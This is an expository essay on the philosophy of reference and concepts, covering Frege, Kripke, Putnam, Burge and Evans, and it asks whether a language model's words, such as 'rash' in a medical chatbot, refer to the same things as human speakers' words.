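# How different minds and machines can refer to the same things and share concepts

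## What it means to share a reference or a concept

Reference is the relation between a word or thought and whatever it stands for. The name "Venus" refers to a planet, and the word "rash" refers to a kind of skin condition. Philosophers of language and mind usually study reference together with concepts, and most of them use "concept" to mean a reusable component of thought. Someone who thinks on Monday that her rash itches, and on Tuesday that rashes can be infectious, uses the concept of a rash both times. People differ in what they know, how they learned it and which senses they have, but they seem to talk about the same things. Explaining how is an old problem, and machines that produce language add new and awkward cases.

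A patient notices a red, itchy patch on her calf and types "I have a rash" into a medical chatbot that was trained only on text. The chatbot asks when the rash appeared and whether it has spread, then sends a summary to a dermatologist, who reads the word "rash" and asks to see the leg. The dermatologist has looked at thousands of rashes. The patient has had perhaps four, and can feel this one. The chatbot has no skin or eyes, and has only what it retained from training on a very large number of sentences people wrote about rashes.

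Whether the three are speaking of the same condition is a separate question from whether they have the same concept of it. They could all be speaking of rashes and still have different concepts of them. The two questions are easy to confuse because someone who says "we mean the same thing" could be answering yes to either.

### Reference and what fixes it

The extension of "rash" is the set of things the word applies to, which is all rashes. Reference and extension are interchangeable for most purposes, but two words can have the same extension and stand for different properties. In the standard philosophical example, the creatures that have hearts are the same creatures that have kidneys, but having a heart is a different property from having kidneys.

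Something must make the word "rash" refer to rashes, and not to rashes and insect bites together, or to red patches of every sort. Philosophers call this reference-fixing. Spelling can't fix the reference, since the same four letters have a different meaning in "a rash decision". The speaker's definition or mental picture doesn't fix it either. Suppose the patient thinks that any group of red spots is a rash, and she calls the flea bites on her calf a rash. The dermatologist tells her that she is mistaken. She can only be mistaken if her word already excludes flea bites, even though her mental picture includes them and she has just applied the word to some.

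Shea (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Concepts*, points out that what a concept "picks out" can mean either what it refers to or what a thinker sorts under it. These can differ, because a thinker can sort things wrongly. On most current theories, according to Shea, some special relation between the mind and the world establishes reference. These theories are externalist, meaning that what a word or concept refers to depends partly on facts outside the thinker's head, such as her history, surroundings or community.

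### Frege's puzzle

The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument that a concept involves more than its referent. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. An astronomer who does not know this learns nothing from "Hesperus is Hesperus", but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be a discovery for her. Yet each sentence identifies the same planet with itself. If a concept were only its referent, the two sentences would express the same thought, and nobody who knew the first could learn anything from the second. Astronomers did learn something from the second, so an astronomer who does not yet know it has two concepts of one planet.

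Onofri (2017), in *The Publicity of Thought*, turns this into a test. If someone can rationally believe that a thing has a property when she thinks of it in one way, and at the same time believe that it lacks the property when she thinks of it in another, then she has two different thoughts. An astronomer who believes that Hesperus is bright and Phosphorus is not is wrong about the sky, but she can still be rational, because she could discover her mistake only by observation and not by logic alone.

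"Shingles" and "herpes zoster" are two names for one disease, but a patient who accepts that she has shingles may sincerely deny that she has herpes zoster. So two terms can refer to the same thing without expressing the same concept. It is safer to infer a shared reference from a shared concept, since a concept that did not apply to rashes would hardly be the concept of a rash.

### How concepts can vary

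One thinker's concept may differ from another's in three respects. Two concepts have the same referential content if they refer to the same thing. They have the same cognitive significance if it is obvious to the thinker, without checking, that they are about the same thing. The astronomer's two concepts do not meet this second condition. Each concept also comes with a conception, which is the set of beliefs, remembered examples, images and associations that the thinker attaches to it. Conceptions change all the time. A patient who reads up on eczema over lunch has a different conception of rashes by the afternoon, but nobody would say that she has replaced her old concept with a new one.

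Many psychologists use the word "concept" for stored information, while many philosophers use it for a component of thought. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, separates the two by comparing a concept to a key that unlocks the information. O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak (2024), in *Concepts are Containers*, prefer to call it a container. They say psychologists tend to talk about the contents, as people do when they call a DVD boring and mean the film, while philosophers tend to talk about the label. They also hold that the contents determine what kind of thing the concept refers to, which an externalist would resist. Someone who asks whether a chatbot "has the concept" of a rash should first decide whether they mean the component or the information, since the answers could differ.

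The dermatologist and the patient share referential content, at least on any externalist view that lets the dermatologist correct the patient about the flea bites. Whether the chatbot shares it too is disputed. Its word "rash" may refer to rashes, or it may only produce strings of letters that refer when people read them. Part of the dispute depends on whether its makers built it to diagnose people or only to continue text.

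Cognitive significance is harder to compare because it is defined for a single thinker, but the definition can be extended to two. The philosopher Brian Loar imagined two people who watch a man being interviewed on television and don't realise that they also see him every morning on their train. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other takes her to mean the man on the train. They are thinking of the same person, but the listener has still misunderstood her. This kind of misunderstanding doesn't normally happen with "rash". When the dermatologist reads that the patient's rash appeared after a walk in long grass, he starts to reason about ticks without needing an extra premise that by "rash" the patient means a rash. By that standard, the patient and the dermatologist match. The chatbot also matches them if it processes the word as directly as the dermatologist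 does and has a concept of a rash at all.

Their conceptions, however, differ. The dermatologist has a trained eye, a memory of past cases and a theory of causes. The patient has the itch, some worry and a memory of having hives at age nine. The chatbot may have more textbook information than either of them and no experience of how a rash looks or feels. This combination would be strange in a person, because people who only half understand a common ailment have usually encountered it but lack the theory.

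### Why concepts should be shareable

Philosophers have mostly resisted the conclusion that no two people ever have the same concept, which one might draw if concepts varied as freely as conceptions do. Their reasons concern things that people evidently manage to do.

In the quarrel about the flea bites, the patient says that she has a rash and the dermatologist says that she does not. They contradict each other only if they mean the same thing by "rash". Otherwise the dispute is merely verbal, to use a distinction that O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak borrow from David Chalmers. In a merely verbal dispute, each party has a different proposition in mind, and the dispute may vanish once they notice. Likewise, two people who both say "it's a rash" have not agreed about anything if they mean different things by it.

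Communication gives a related reason. The philosopher Richard Heck describes, but rejects, a "natural conception" of communication, which Onofri discusses at length. On this view, a hearer who grasps an assertion comes to have the same thought the speaker was trying to convey. Memory seems to need something similar within one person's life. If the patient still believes on Friday what she came to believe on Monday, she must be able to have the same thought on both days.

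Lalumera (2005), in *Are Concepts Public?*, sets out Jerry Fodor's argument that everyday psychological explanations also depend on shared concepts. Fodor took "Thirsty people seek water" to be a typical generalisation of everyday psychology. It explains what many people do by attributing to them all a desire for the same thing. If everyone else's concept of water differed from Fodor's, only Fodor would ever have wanted water, in his sense of the word, and the generalisation would apply only to him. Similarly, "people who think they have an infectious rash stay away from newborns" explains the behaviour of both patients and dermatologists only if both can think that they have an infectious rash.

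Fodor seems to require too close a match between people's concepts. Lalumera distinguishes three standards. The strictest requires the same referent and the same cognitive content, her term for whatever distinguishes two concepts of one thing. A looser standard requires the same referent and similar cognitive content, and the loosest requires only the same referent. Andy Clark and Jesse Prinz had already replied to Fodor that similarity is enough, since we can explain why people with bad backs go to chiropractors without supposing that they all conceive of backs identically. Lalumera goes further, holding that the same referent is enough for communication to begin and that talking to one another then makes people's concepts more alike. This fits the clinic rather well, where the dermatologist spends a good part of a consultation bringing the patient's conception closer to his own.

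A strict standard for sharing concepts is also hard to reconcile with Frege's puzzle. Shareability favours coarse distinctions between concepts, so that different people can have the same ones, but the astronomer who doesn't realise that Hesperus is Phosphorus gives us reason to draw finer distinctions. Holism, on which a concept's identity depends on all of a thinker's beliefs or inferences, easily separates the concepts of Hesperus and Phosphorus, but it implies that two people almost never share a thought.

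The conflict is clearest when one person has two concepts and the other has one. Let S be the patient's concept of shingles, Z her concept of herpes zoster, and D the single concept of the dermatologist, who knows that the disease has two names. Any reason to identify D with S seems an equally good reason to identify it with Z. But if D = S and D = Z, then S = Z, and Frege's test has shown that S and Z are different. Onofri finds a roughly similar argument in Mark Crimmins, whose example was a man convinced that Hume's *Treatise* was two books. Crimmins concluded that beliefs are private to each believer. In *The Myth of Concept Publicity*, Duhau Girola (2012) also gives up the claim that concepts are public, arguing that a theory of concepts doesn't need it but must explain Frege's cases.

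Onofri argues that both demands can be met if the identity of thoughts depends on how they are related to one another. Bourdoncle, in *Shareability of Thought and Frege's Constraint*, objects that Onofri's proposal fails Frege's test, and offers a repair. The question is unsettled, but it is less of a problem for the word "rash" than it might seem, because the argument requires someone with two concepts of the same thing, and most people have only one concept of a rash.

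### What a language model consists of

The chatbot in the example runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit has an activation, a number it computes from the activations of the units feeding into it. The adjustable strengths of the connections between units make up most of the network's parameters. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a series of layers.

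OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released openly in August 2025, has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the width of the channel that runs through those layers as 2,880, so the model's state for a given token at each layer is a list of 2,880 numbers. Just as two numbers locate a point on a map, these numbers locate a point in a 2,880-dimensional space, called an activation space. Distances in this space are as easy to calculate as distances on a map. A token's position also depends on the text before it, so the "rash" in "an itchy rash" and the "rash" that follows "his decision was" can be far apart.

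A network trained by prediction receives a stretch of text, such as "The rash on her arm was red and", and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. Training repeats these steps over an enormous quantity of text. The procedure involves only what people wrote, not the rash itself.

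Developers usually then train the network further, for instance by rewarding answers that human judges prefer or by refining it for a specific task. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international scientific assessment, explains that much of the recent improvement in AI systems comes from this later stage, called post-training. Post-training matters to philosophy as well as engineering, because a network that only continues text and one that developers have retrained to advise patients may be nearly identical inside but have different purposes.

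Systems also differ in their inputs and outputs. Google's MedGemma, a family of medical models, accepts images. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) includes prompts with multiple-choice medical questions in plain text, and one with a picture and the question "what is the most likely dermatology condition?" A model that answers the picture question is responding, through a camera, to light reflected from somebody's skin, while the chatbot in the example responds only to descriptions. Other systems use tools to search the internet, run programs or, in a few cases, move a robot.

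Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), ask anyone who makes a claim about what a machine understands to say which system they mean. It could be a general type of network, one particular trained network, that network with access to tools, or even the network and its human user taken as a unit. For example, a text-only chatbot and a dermatologist who examines a patient's leg might together be able to tell flea bites from a rash when the chatbot alone could not.

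### What "different cognitive architecture" covers

Scientists were asking whether animals, infants and patients with brain injuries have concepts long before there were language models, as the talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes. The abstract also claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. It gives no data and has not been peer reviewed, so this claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

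Thinkers who differ in "cognitive architecture" may have different senses. The patient feels the itch, the dermatologist sees the patch, and the chatbot receives text. How much this matters depends on how far a concept consists of sensory and bodily experience, and some psychologists have argued that concepts consist entirely of such experience. Shea cites evidence against this view. Patients who had lost the motor abilities and motor activations that go with a concept such as "hammer" could still name pictures of the objects and say what people use them for. But these patients had presumably used hammers before they fell ill, so the finding provides little evidence about a system that never held one.

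They may also have different internal codes. A brain uses living cells and a language model uses lists of numbers, but even in two networks of the same design, corresponding units usually respond to different things. Training starts from random parameters, so the unit that responds strongly to "rash" in one network may not respond to anything similar in the other. Comparing the networks therefore requires something other than individual units, such as the pattern of distances between the points that represent "rash", "hives" and "sunburn" in each network.

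The dermatologist, the patient and the chatbot may also have learned about rashes in different ways. The dermatologist learned from teachers, textbooks and patients, while the patient learned the word as a child, probably from a parent looking at her arm. Sentences written by millions of people shaped the chatbot's parameters. It has no record of most of those people, and some of them were surely wrong about rashes.

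## How speakers who think differently can name the same thing

People who learned a word from different sources can still mean the same thing by it, and it is easiest to see how with proper names. Two people who mention Aristotle have usually read different books or half remember different lessons, and neither has met him. For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation was that they could still mean the same man because each knew enough about him to single him out.

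### Names as descriptions

Gottlob Frege and the English philosopher Bertrand Russell both held that an ordinary name is short for a definite description, such as "the teacher of Alexander the Great", and refers to whoever fits it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke set out to refute this theory in *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures he gave in 1970, but he also explained its appeal. Nobody alive can point to Napoleon, and a speaker asked whom she means will answer that he was emperor of the French and lost at Waterloo, so it is natural to think that the name refers to him because of this knowledge. The theory also offers an answer to Frege's puzzle. If "Hesperus" is short for "the star we see in the evening" and "Phosphorus" for "the star we see in the morning", that explains how astronomers could learn something from "Hesperus is Phosphorus".

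Frege noticed that speakers may attach different descriptions to the same name. One speaker might take "Aristotle" to mean Plato's pupil who taught Alexander, while another takes it to mean Alexander's teacher from Stagira. "Aristotle was born in Stagira" is then news to the first speaker and trivial to the second. Frege tolerated this in everyday speech as long as both descriptions fitted the same man, but he wanted to keep it out of science.

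In 1958 the philosopher John Searle replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions. As Kripke states the cluster theory, everything a speaker believes about the bearer of a name counts, but some beliefs count more than others. The name refers to the one thing that satisfies most of these beliefs by weight. If no single thing does, the name doesn't refer.

On this theory, each speaker's own beliefs determine what a name refers to. Two speakers refer to the same thing only if each has beliefs that single something out and both sets of beliefs are mostly true of the same thing. The beliefs don't have to be identical, since "Plato's pupil who taught Alexander" and "the founder of the Lyceum" both fit Aristotle. Kripke notes the odd result that if someone's beliefs about Walter Scott happened to be much truer of Salvador Dalí, their "Walter Scott" would refer to Dalí.

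### Ignorance and error

Most people who use a name cannot single out its bearer. Asked about Cicero, they say he was a famous Roman orator, but they don't suppose that Rome had only one. In one of Kripke's examples, someone who has merely heard of Richard Feynman says that he is a physicist or something, and might say the same of Feynman's colleague Murray Gell-Mann. None of this person's beliefs favours one man over the other, so the description theory implies that his "Feynman" refers to neither. Kripke thinks it plainly refers to Feynman. Other speakers have a description that seems more specific but is circular. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but can explain the theory only as Einstein's.

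A speaker can also have a description that fits exactly one person, but the wrong one. Many people know nothing about the logician Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the description theory, people who know only that one thing about Gödel would be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", and what they say would be true. Kripke judges that they would be saying something false about Gödel.

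The argument relies on a judgement about an invented case, so someone who doesn't share the judgement has no reason to accept the conclusion. Kripke therefore adds a case he believes to be real. Many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first and that Peano said so in a footnote. People who repeat the mistake have a false belief about Peano, and it would be strange to credit them with a true belief about Dedekind instead.

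A defender of descriptions can fall back on "the man to whom people attribute the proof". But if everyone in a community fixes the reference that way, the description is circular, because it identifies the man only as the one they attribute the proof to. Peter Strawson had suggested a less circular version, in which a speaker borrows the reference from someone else, as in "the man Joe calls Gödel". This works as long as Joe's reference doesn't depend on the speaker's. It also requires the speaker to know where he got the name, and Kripke describes a man who gets this wrong. He learned "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the orator, but later comes to think he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a notorious German spy. On Strawson's account he now refers to the spy, but surely he is still talking about the orator. According to Kripke, the reference depends on where the speaker actually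 got the name.

### How a name travels

Kripke's alternative begins with someone giving a thing a name, which he calls an initial baptism. The namer may point to a star and say "That is Alpha Centauri". She must perceive the star, attend to it and intend the name to refer to it, but she doesn't have to know what a star is made of, or even that it is a star.

A speaker can also name something by describing it, without ever perceiving it. Kripke's example is the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of others. If he named it before anyone had seen it, he fixed the reference of "Neptune" as the planet causing those disturbances. Kripke insists that such a description doesn't give the name's meaning. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, the planet would not have disturbed those orbits, but it would still have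 been Neptune. That supposition would make no sense if "Neptune" meant "the planet that causes these disturbances". Once the description has fixed the reference, later speakers can use the name without remembering the description.

The name then spreads as parents talk about their child to friends, who mention her to other people, and so on until the name reaches someone who has never been near her. Nobody in this chain has to describe her accurately or remember who they heard the name from.

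When the receiver learns a name, she must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Kripke imagines hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding that it would suit his pet aardvark. The aardvark's name is causally connected to the emperor, but Kripke has started a new practice, and his "Napoleon" refers to the animal. The intention can't require much reflection, since small children learn names without having a notion of reference. The receiver also doesn't need to be able to say who the bearer is. She can intend to talk about whoever her friend was talking about while knowing almost nothing else about that person.

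Kripke called this a better "picture" than the description theory, but declined to call it a theory. One reason is that a causal chain isn't enough to secure reference. The name "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but children who use it are probably not referring to him. In another of Kripke's cases, a teacher picks the name "George Smith" at random and tells her class that George Smith was the first to square the circle. Her neighbour happens to have that name, but it isn't clear that her pupils now have a false belief about him. The account also relies on the receiver's intention to keep the same reference, which already involves the notion of reference. It explains how speakers preserve a reference that somebody has established, but explains much less about what reference is.

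One could still put the whole account into a description, such as "whoever was called Gödel by the people I got the name from". Kripke replies that such a description would occur only to someone who had already mastered a complicated theory of reference. The explanation would then come from the theory, which ordinary speakers don't need in order to use names.

### Kinds, and Twin Earth

The later part of *Naming and Necessity* extends the account to words for kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger". In a simplified version, someone points to some nuggets and uses "gold" to name the substance that almost all of them are made of. "Almost all" allows for a few pieces of fool's gold. Whether something else is gold depends on what that substance is, which the namer may not know. Chemists found out much later that gold is the element with atomic number 79. By then the word had long since passed from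 speaker to speaker, as a proper name does, and reached people who had never seen any gold.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar view, and in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975) he used it to challenge two assumptions. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. Together they imply that two speakers in the same psychological state have words with the same extension. Putnam counts only psychological states that could exist whatever else there was in the world, which excludes being jealous of an actual rival.

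He then describes Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750, Oscar, a typical English speaker on Earth, has a counterpart on Twin Earth who is as similar to him as the reader likes, down to his feelings and the sentences running through his head. No one on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his counterpart's refers to XYZ, so their shared psychological state can't determine the word's extension.

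Putnam holds that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, rather than applying to both H2O and XYZ until chemists narrowed it. His argument depends on what people mean when they point to a glass and say "this is water". They mean that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass holds what they and their neighbours usually call water. If it turns out to hold gin, they withdraw the definition. It may take centuries of research to discover whether two samples are the same liquid, but an English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would still have been making a mistake by his own standard. A critic could reply that nobody in 1750 had such a definite standard. Putnam's argument requires speakers to have been interested in the liquid's hidden nature, and not just in how it looks and tastes.

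### Elms, beeches and other people's knowledge

In Putnam's other famous example, he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He had exactly the same "concept" of both, that of a common deciduous tree, though what he calls a concept is closer to a conception. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. If he had called a beech in his garden an elm, he would have been wrong.

Putnam explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Gold matters to people who wear wedding rings and to people who sell them, but few of them can test whether a ring is gold. They can rely on other members of the community who can. Philosophers call this deference: using a word with the meaning it has for people who know more. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes many people to operate, and contrasts them with a hammer, which one person can use. He doesn't think every word works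 this way. Everybody can recognise a chair, and before chemistry there were no experts on water to defer to. In 1750, the reference of Oscar's "water" therefore depended on the liquid in the lakes. The reference of Putnam's "elm" depended on botanists and gardeners as well as on trees.

A reader may be willing to grant all this about words and still think that people's thoughts are their own business.

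In *Individualism and the mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) argues that thoughts depend on the community too. His example is a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary beliefs about it, such as that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. He then comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

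Burge then imagines that the same man had grown up in a different community. His body, his pains and the words he hears and speaks are the same up to the moment he tells the doctor his fear. The only difference is that doctors and dictionaries there also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge says the man would have had no way to pick up the notion of arthritis in that community. He therefore has no beliefs about arthritis, and what he tells the doctor may well be true. So the contents of his beliefs differ between the two cases, although everything inside him is the same.

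Burge's view also corrects Putnam's, according to a review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" suggests that Oscar and his counterpart differ only in their surroundings. Burge holds that their thoughts also differ, partly because of their surroundings.

A sceptic could say that the patient only believed that his thigh had the disease people call "arthritis", which he would believe in either community. This doesn't fit the conversation very well, since he seems to be worried about a disease, not a word. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, maintains that Burge's argument falls far short of establishing what philosophers on both sides have claimed it does. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now". She was right about the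 general trend, but Burge's conclusion about thoughts is more contentious than the claim that "elm" refers to elms when Putnam says it.

### When the reference shifts

In 1973 the British philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that a name can come to refer to something else without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard, and the name came to refer to the island. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) uses a slightly simplified history to show why this is a problem for Kripke. Polo intended to use the name as the sailors did, and his readers intended to use it as he did. Every link in the chain meets Kripke's condition and the chain leads back to the mainland, yet the name now refers to the island. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess 2014) dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century.

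Evans also imagined a nurse who accidentally swaps two babies after their mothers have named them. Nobody ever notices, and one of them grows up being called Jack. The name "Jack" then refers to him, although the mother who chose it gave it to the other baby.

Evans concluded that causation matters, but as the link between a thing and the information people associate with its name. He proposed that a name generally refers to the main source of that information. Most of what people believe about Madagascar now comes from the island, so the name refers to the island. The proposal also correctly implies that "Gödel" refers to Gödel if most of what a community believes about him comes from him, even if the belief about the proof is false.

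Kripke replies in an addendum that people use names to communicate, so a present intention to refer to the island can override a distant link to the mainland. He admits that stating this precisely would take more work. The philosopher Michael Devitt suggested that a name can be grounded in its bearer many times. Every time someone looks at the island and calls it Madagascar, the connection gets stronger, and eventually these groundings outweigh the first. Michaelson prefers to say that a baptism can happen without anyone intending it. Whether an utterance is a mere mistake or the start of a new practice may depend on what happens afterwards, just as Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals became the first instance of scat singing because other people took up the style.

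Under each of these repairs, speakers' intentions to preserve a name's reference no longer guarantee that they all refer to the same thing. A thirteenth-century sailor and a modern tourist may be linked by an unbroken chain of speakers with that intention and still be talking about different places.

### Which kind did the namer name?

The baptism itself raises a further problem, because pointing alone doesn't settle what the new word stands for. The nuggets in Kripke's pile are samples of gold, but they are also samples of metal and of matter in general. Someone who points to a cat is also pointing to a mammal, and to the front half of a cat. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", because the namer could have named the sample as gold or as metal.

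Putnam and Kripke, the founders of the account, had both seen part of the difficulty. Putnam noted that "this is water" usually means "this liquid is water", even when the speaker leaves out the word "liquid". Kripke conceded that "gold" is as vague as the notion of "same kind", but said that the vagueness doesn't usually matter in practice.

Devitt and Kim Sterelny answered with a hybrid theory in *Language and Reality* (1987). To ground a name, the namer must be in causal contact with the thing and think of it, at some level, as belonging to a general category such as "animal" or "material object". The description theory is thus partly right about the first naming, though people who borrow the name later don't need the category.

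Requiring a namer to have a category in mind causes a problem if the category is wrong. Putnam had imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars. He thought people would then say that cats had turned out to be robots. Jerrold Katz thought that, strictly, it would have turned out that there are no cats. If a namer must think of cats as animals, and must be right about that, Katz's answer seems to follow. A looser category such as "material object" avoids this result, but it does little to distinguish cats from mammals. The theory also has to explain in some other way what the category itself refers to. David Lewis offered a different kind of help by suggesting that some properties are more natural than others, and so easier to refer to.

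The qua problem matters especially for thinkers with different senses or interests. Suppose one creature sorts things by smell and another by shape, and both stand in front of the same plant and name it. They have had contact with the same sample, but if their categories differ, they may have named different kinds.

### How little a borrower can know

People who borrow a word from others can refer to things with it more easily, though perhaps they need some minimum knowledge of what it names. Putnam imagines a speaker who knows only that tigers are physical objects. His "tiger" still refers to tigers when he says "tigers have mass". But if he points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, there isn't much point in discussing tigers with him, and Putnam says he hasn't acquired the word.

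To count as knowing a word like "gold", a speaker must know its stereotype, a conventional idea of what such things are like, which may be inaccurate. The stereotype of gold includes being yellow, although Putnam says pure gold is nearly white. How much a speaker must know varies with the community. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards but not elms from beeches, while Putnam imagines a tribe that expects everyone to know its trees. Proper names require even less, perhaps nothing beyond the name itself.

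Putnam also says that if a person uses a word wildly enough, the community won't assign it the standard extension. He doesn't say where the line is between someone who refers to tigers but knows hardly anything about them and someone whose use of the word is so wild that he isn't referring to tigers. The patient in the first consultation calls flea bites a rash, but she is clearly still referring to rashes when she uses the word, since she knows that rashes are on the skin and often itch.

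### Speakers who are built differently

If Kripke and Putnam are broadly right, comparing what goes on inside two speakers cannot settle whether they refer to the same thing. Oscar and his counterpart match inside but refer to different liquids. Putnam and a botanist refer to the same trees even though their knowledge of trees is very different. To settle the question, one would have to trace where each speaker got the word, what earlier users applied it to, and whether the reference shifted along the way.

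A difference in build could still affect what a speaker can single out when she names something for the first time. It could also affect whether a speaker who borrows a word intends to keep using it as others do, or has anything that would serve in place of that intention. Kripke takes the intention for granted because his borrowers are people. The dispute over language models begins with this intention.

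Speakers can refer to the same thing without sharing a concept of it. Kripke considers someone who detects heat with an instrument but can't feel it, and allows that we might say this person's concept of heat differs from ours even though the referent is the same. He thinks we are less tempted to say this about gold, where it matters little that a metallurgist and someone who has never seen any gold would identify it differently. We are much more tempted to say it about light. A blind man's word "light" refers to the same phenomenon as everyone else's, but he seems to have lost a great deal, perhaps enough for others to say he has a different concept.

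## Whether a language model's words refer because human words do

People wrote the sentences that a language model learns from, and most of those who wrote "rash" were referring to rashes. If a speaker can use a word learned from others to refer to something they know hardly anything about, perhaps a model can too. Sceptics think the model learns only the word's spelling, without acquiring its reference.

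### The ant and the octopus

Putnam, whose Twin Earth thought experiment did much to support externalism, also supplied an example that sceptics can use. In his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Putnam concludes that the line isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and isn't trying to draw him. He argued similarly that a machine that can only exchange text with people, however well it conversed about apples, would have too little contact with apples for its words to be about them.

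The ant's line resembles Churchill by luck, though, while a model's output resembles English because of how the model learned. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a closer case, in which a superintelligent octopus eavesdrops on people on land until it can imitate their messages perfectly. The octopus has access only to what they call form, the observable marks or sounds of a language. It uses the word "coconut" just as the people do, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word to coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that it hasn't learned what the word means, and that a language model is in the same position.

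Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, replies that this is a poor test of reference because it requires a speaker to be able to tell the referent from other things. Kripke's examples of ignorance and error had already made that requirement doubtful. Bender and Koller were in any case asking whether a system could learn meaning from form. The octopus might fail to learn what "coconut" means and still send a message about coconuts, just as a person can pass on a word she doesn't understand.

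### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt Putnam's example. Some ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that reads "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. He has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, since Gödel found the proof. The ants' trail is neither true nor false, but Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. If a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces the same claim, the question is whether its output is more like the trail or the message.

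Their case for the message comes down to four premises:

1. A speaker can refer to a thing without having met it, knowing much about it or being able to recognise it.
2. What connects her word to the thing is the word's history in her community. She may know nothing of that history, or be wrong about it.
3. The words in a model's training text have such histories, because people used them to refer.
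4. When the model produces one of these words, it continues the word's history in the right way.

If all four are true, the model's words refer. Kripke and Putnam argued for the first two, and Luke's case illustrates both. He presumably thinks that his use of "Peano" goes back to whoever found the incompleteness proof, but it goes back to Peano. Luke would still be referring to Peano even if he wrongly believed that Peano's contemporaries called him by that name. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, imagine a case in which contemporaries knew both Peano and Gödel as "Georg Kreisel" and the two men got their present names later.

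The third premise is a reply to Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They treat the training text as mere form, but every sentence in it that a person wrote about a rash is connected to rashes through that person. The model can't inspect that connection, but Luke still refers to Peano even though he can't inspect his connection to Peano either.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved. Their evidence is that current models converse in more or less the ordinary way, and so look more like Luke than like ants. In an earlier version of the paper, they asked whether a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. In the published version, they ask whether the model's use traces back to him through the right kind of chain. This is a looser condition, since a model might continue a chain without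 belonging to a linguistic community. They mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who deny that models belong to our speech communities but think the models' words refer anyway, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible.

If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the surrounding words usually settle which meaning an ambiguous word has, even without a speaker's intention. They also cite research on an earlier model, BERT, whose internal representations of an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses.

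On their view, if engineers on Earth and Twin Earth trained two networks on texts that matched letter for letter, and the networks ended up with identical parameters, one network's "water" would refer to H2O and the other's to XYZ. Putnam said the same about Oscar and his counterpart. The result may look strange, but anyone who accepts it for them can hardly object to it for networks just because the two networks are the same inside.

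### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply published in 2025, Ostertag argues against what he calls naive externalism, the idea that a word's history grounds its reference. He starts from a theory of explanation on which asking why something is so always means asking why it is so *rather than* something else, and a good answer cites a difference between the two. His example is paresis, which only people with untreated syphilis develop, and only about one in ten of them. If John got paresis and José and Maryan didn't, a good explanation is that he had untreated syphilis and they did not, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis.

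On Earth, "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ because H2O is part of the word's history and XYZ is not. But that history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone has pointed to also contained oxygen. Any causal chain that leads back to H2O therefore leads back to oxygen as well.

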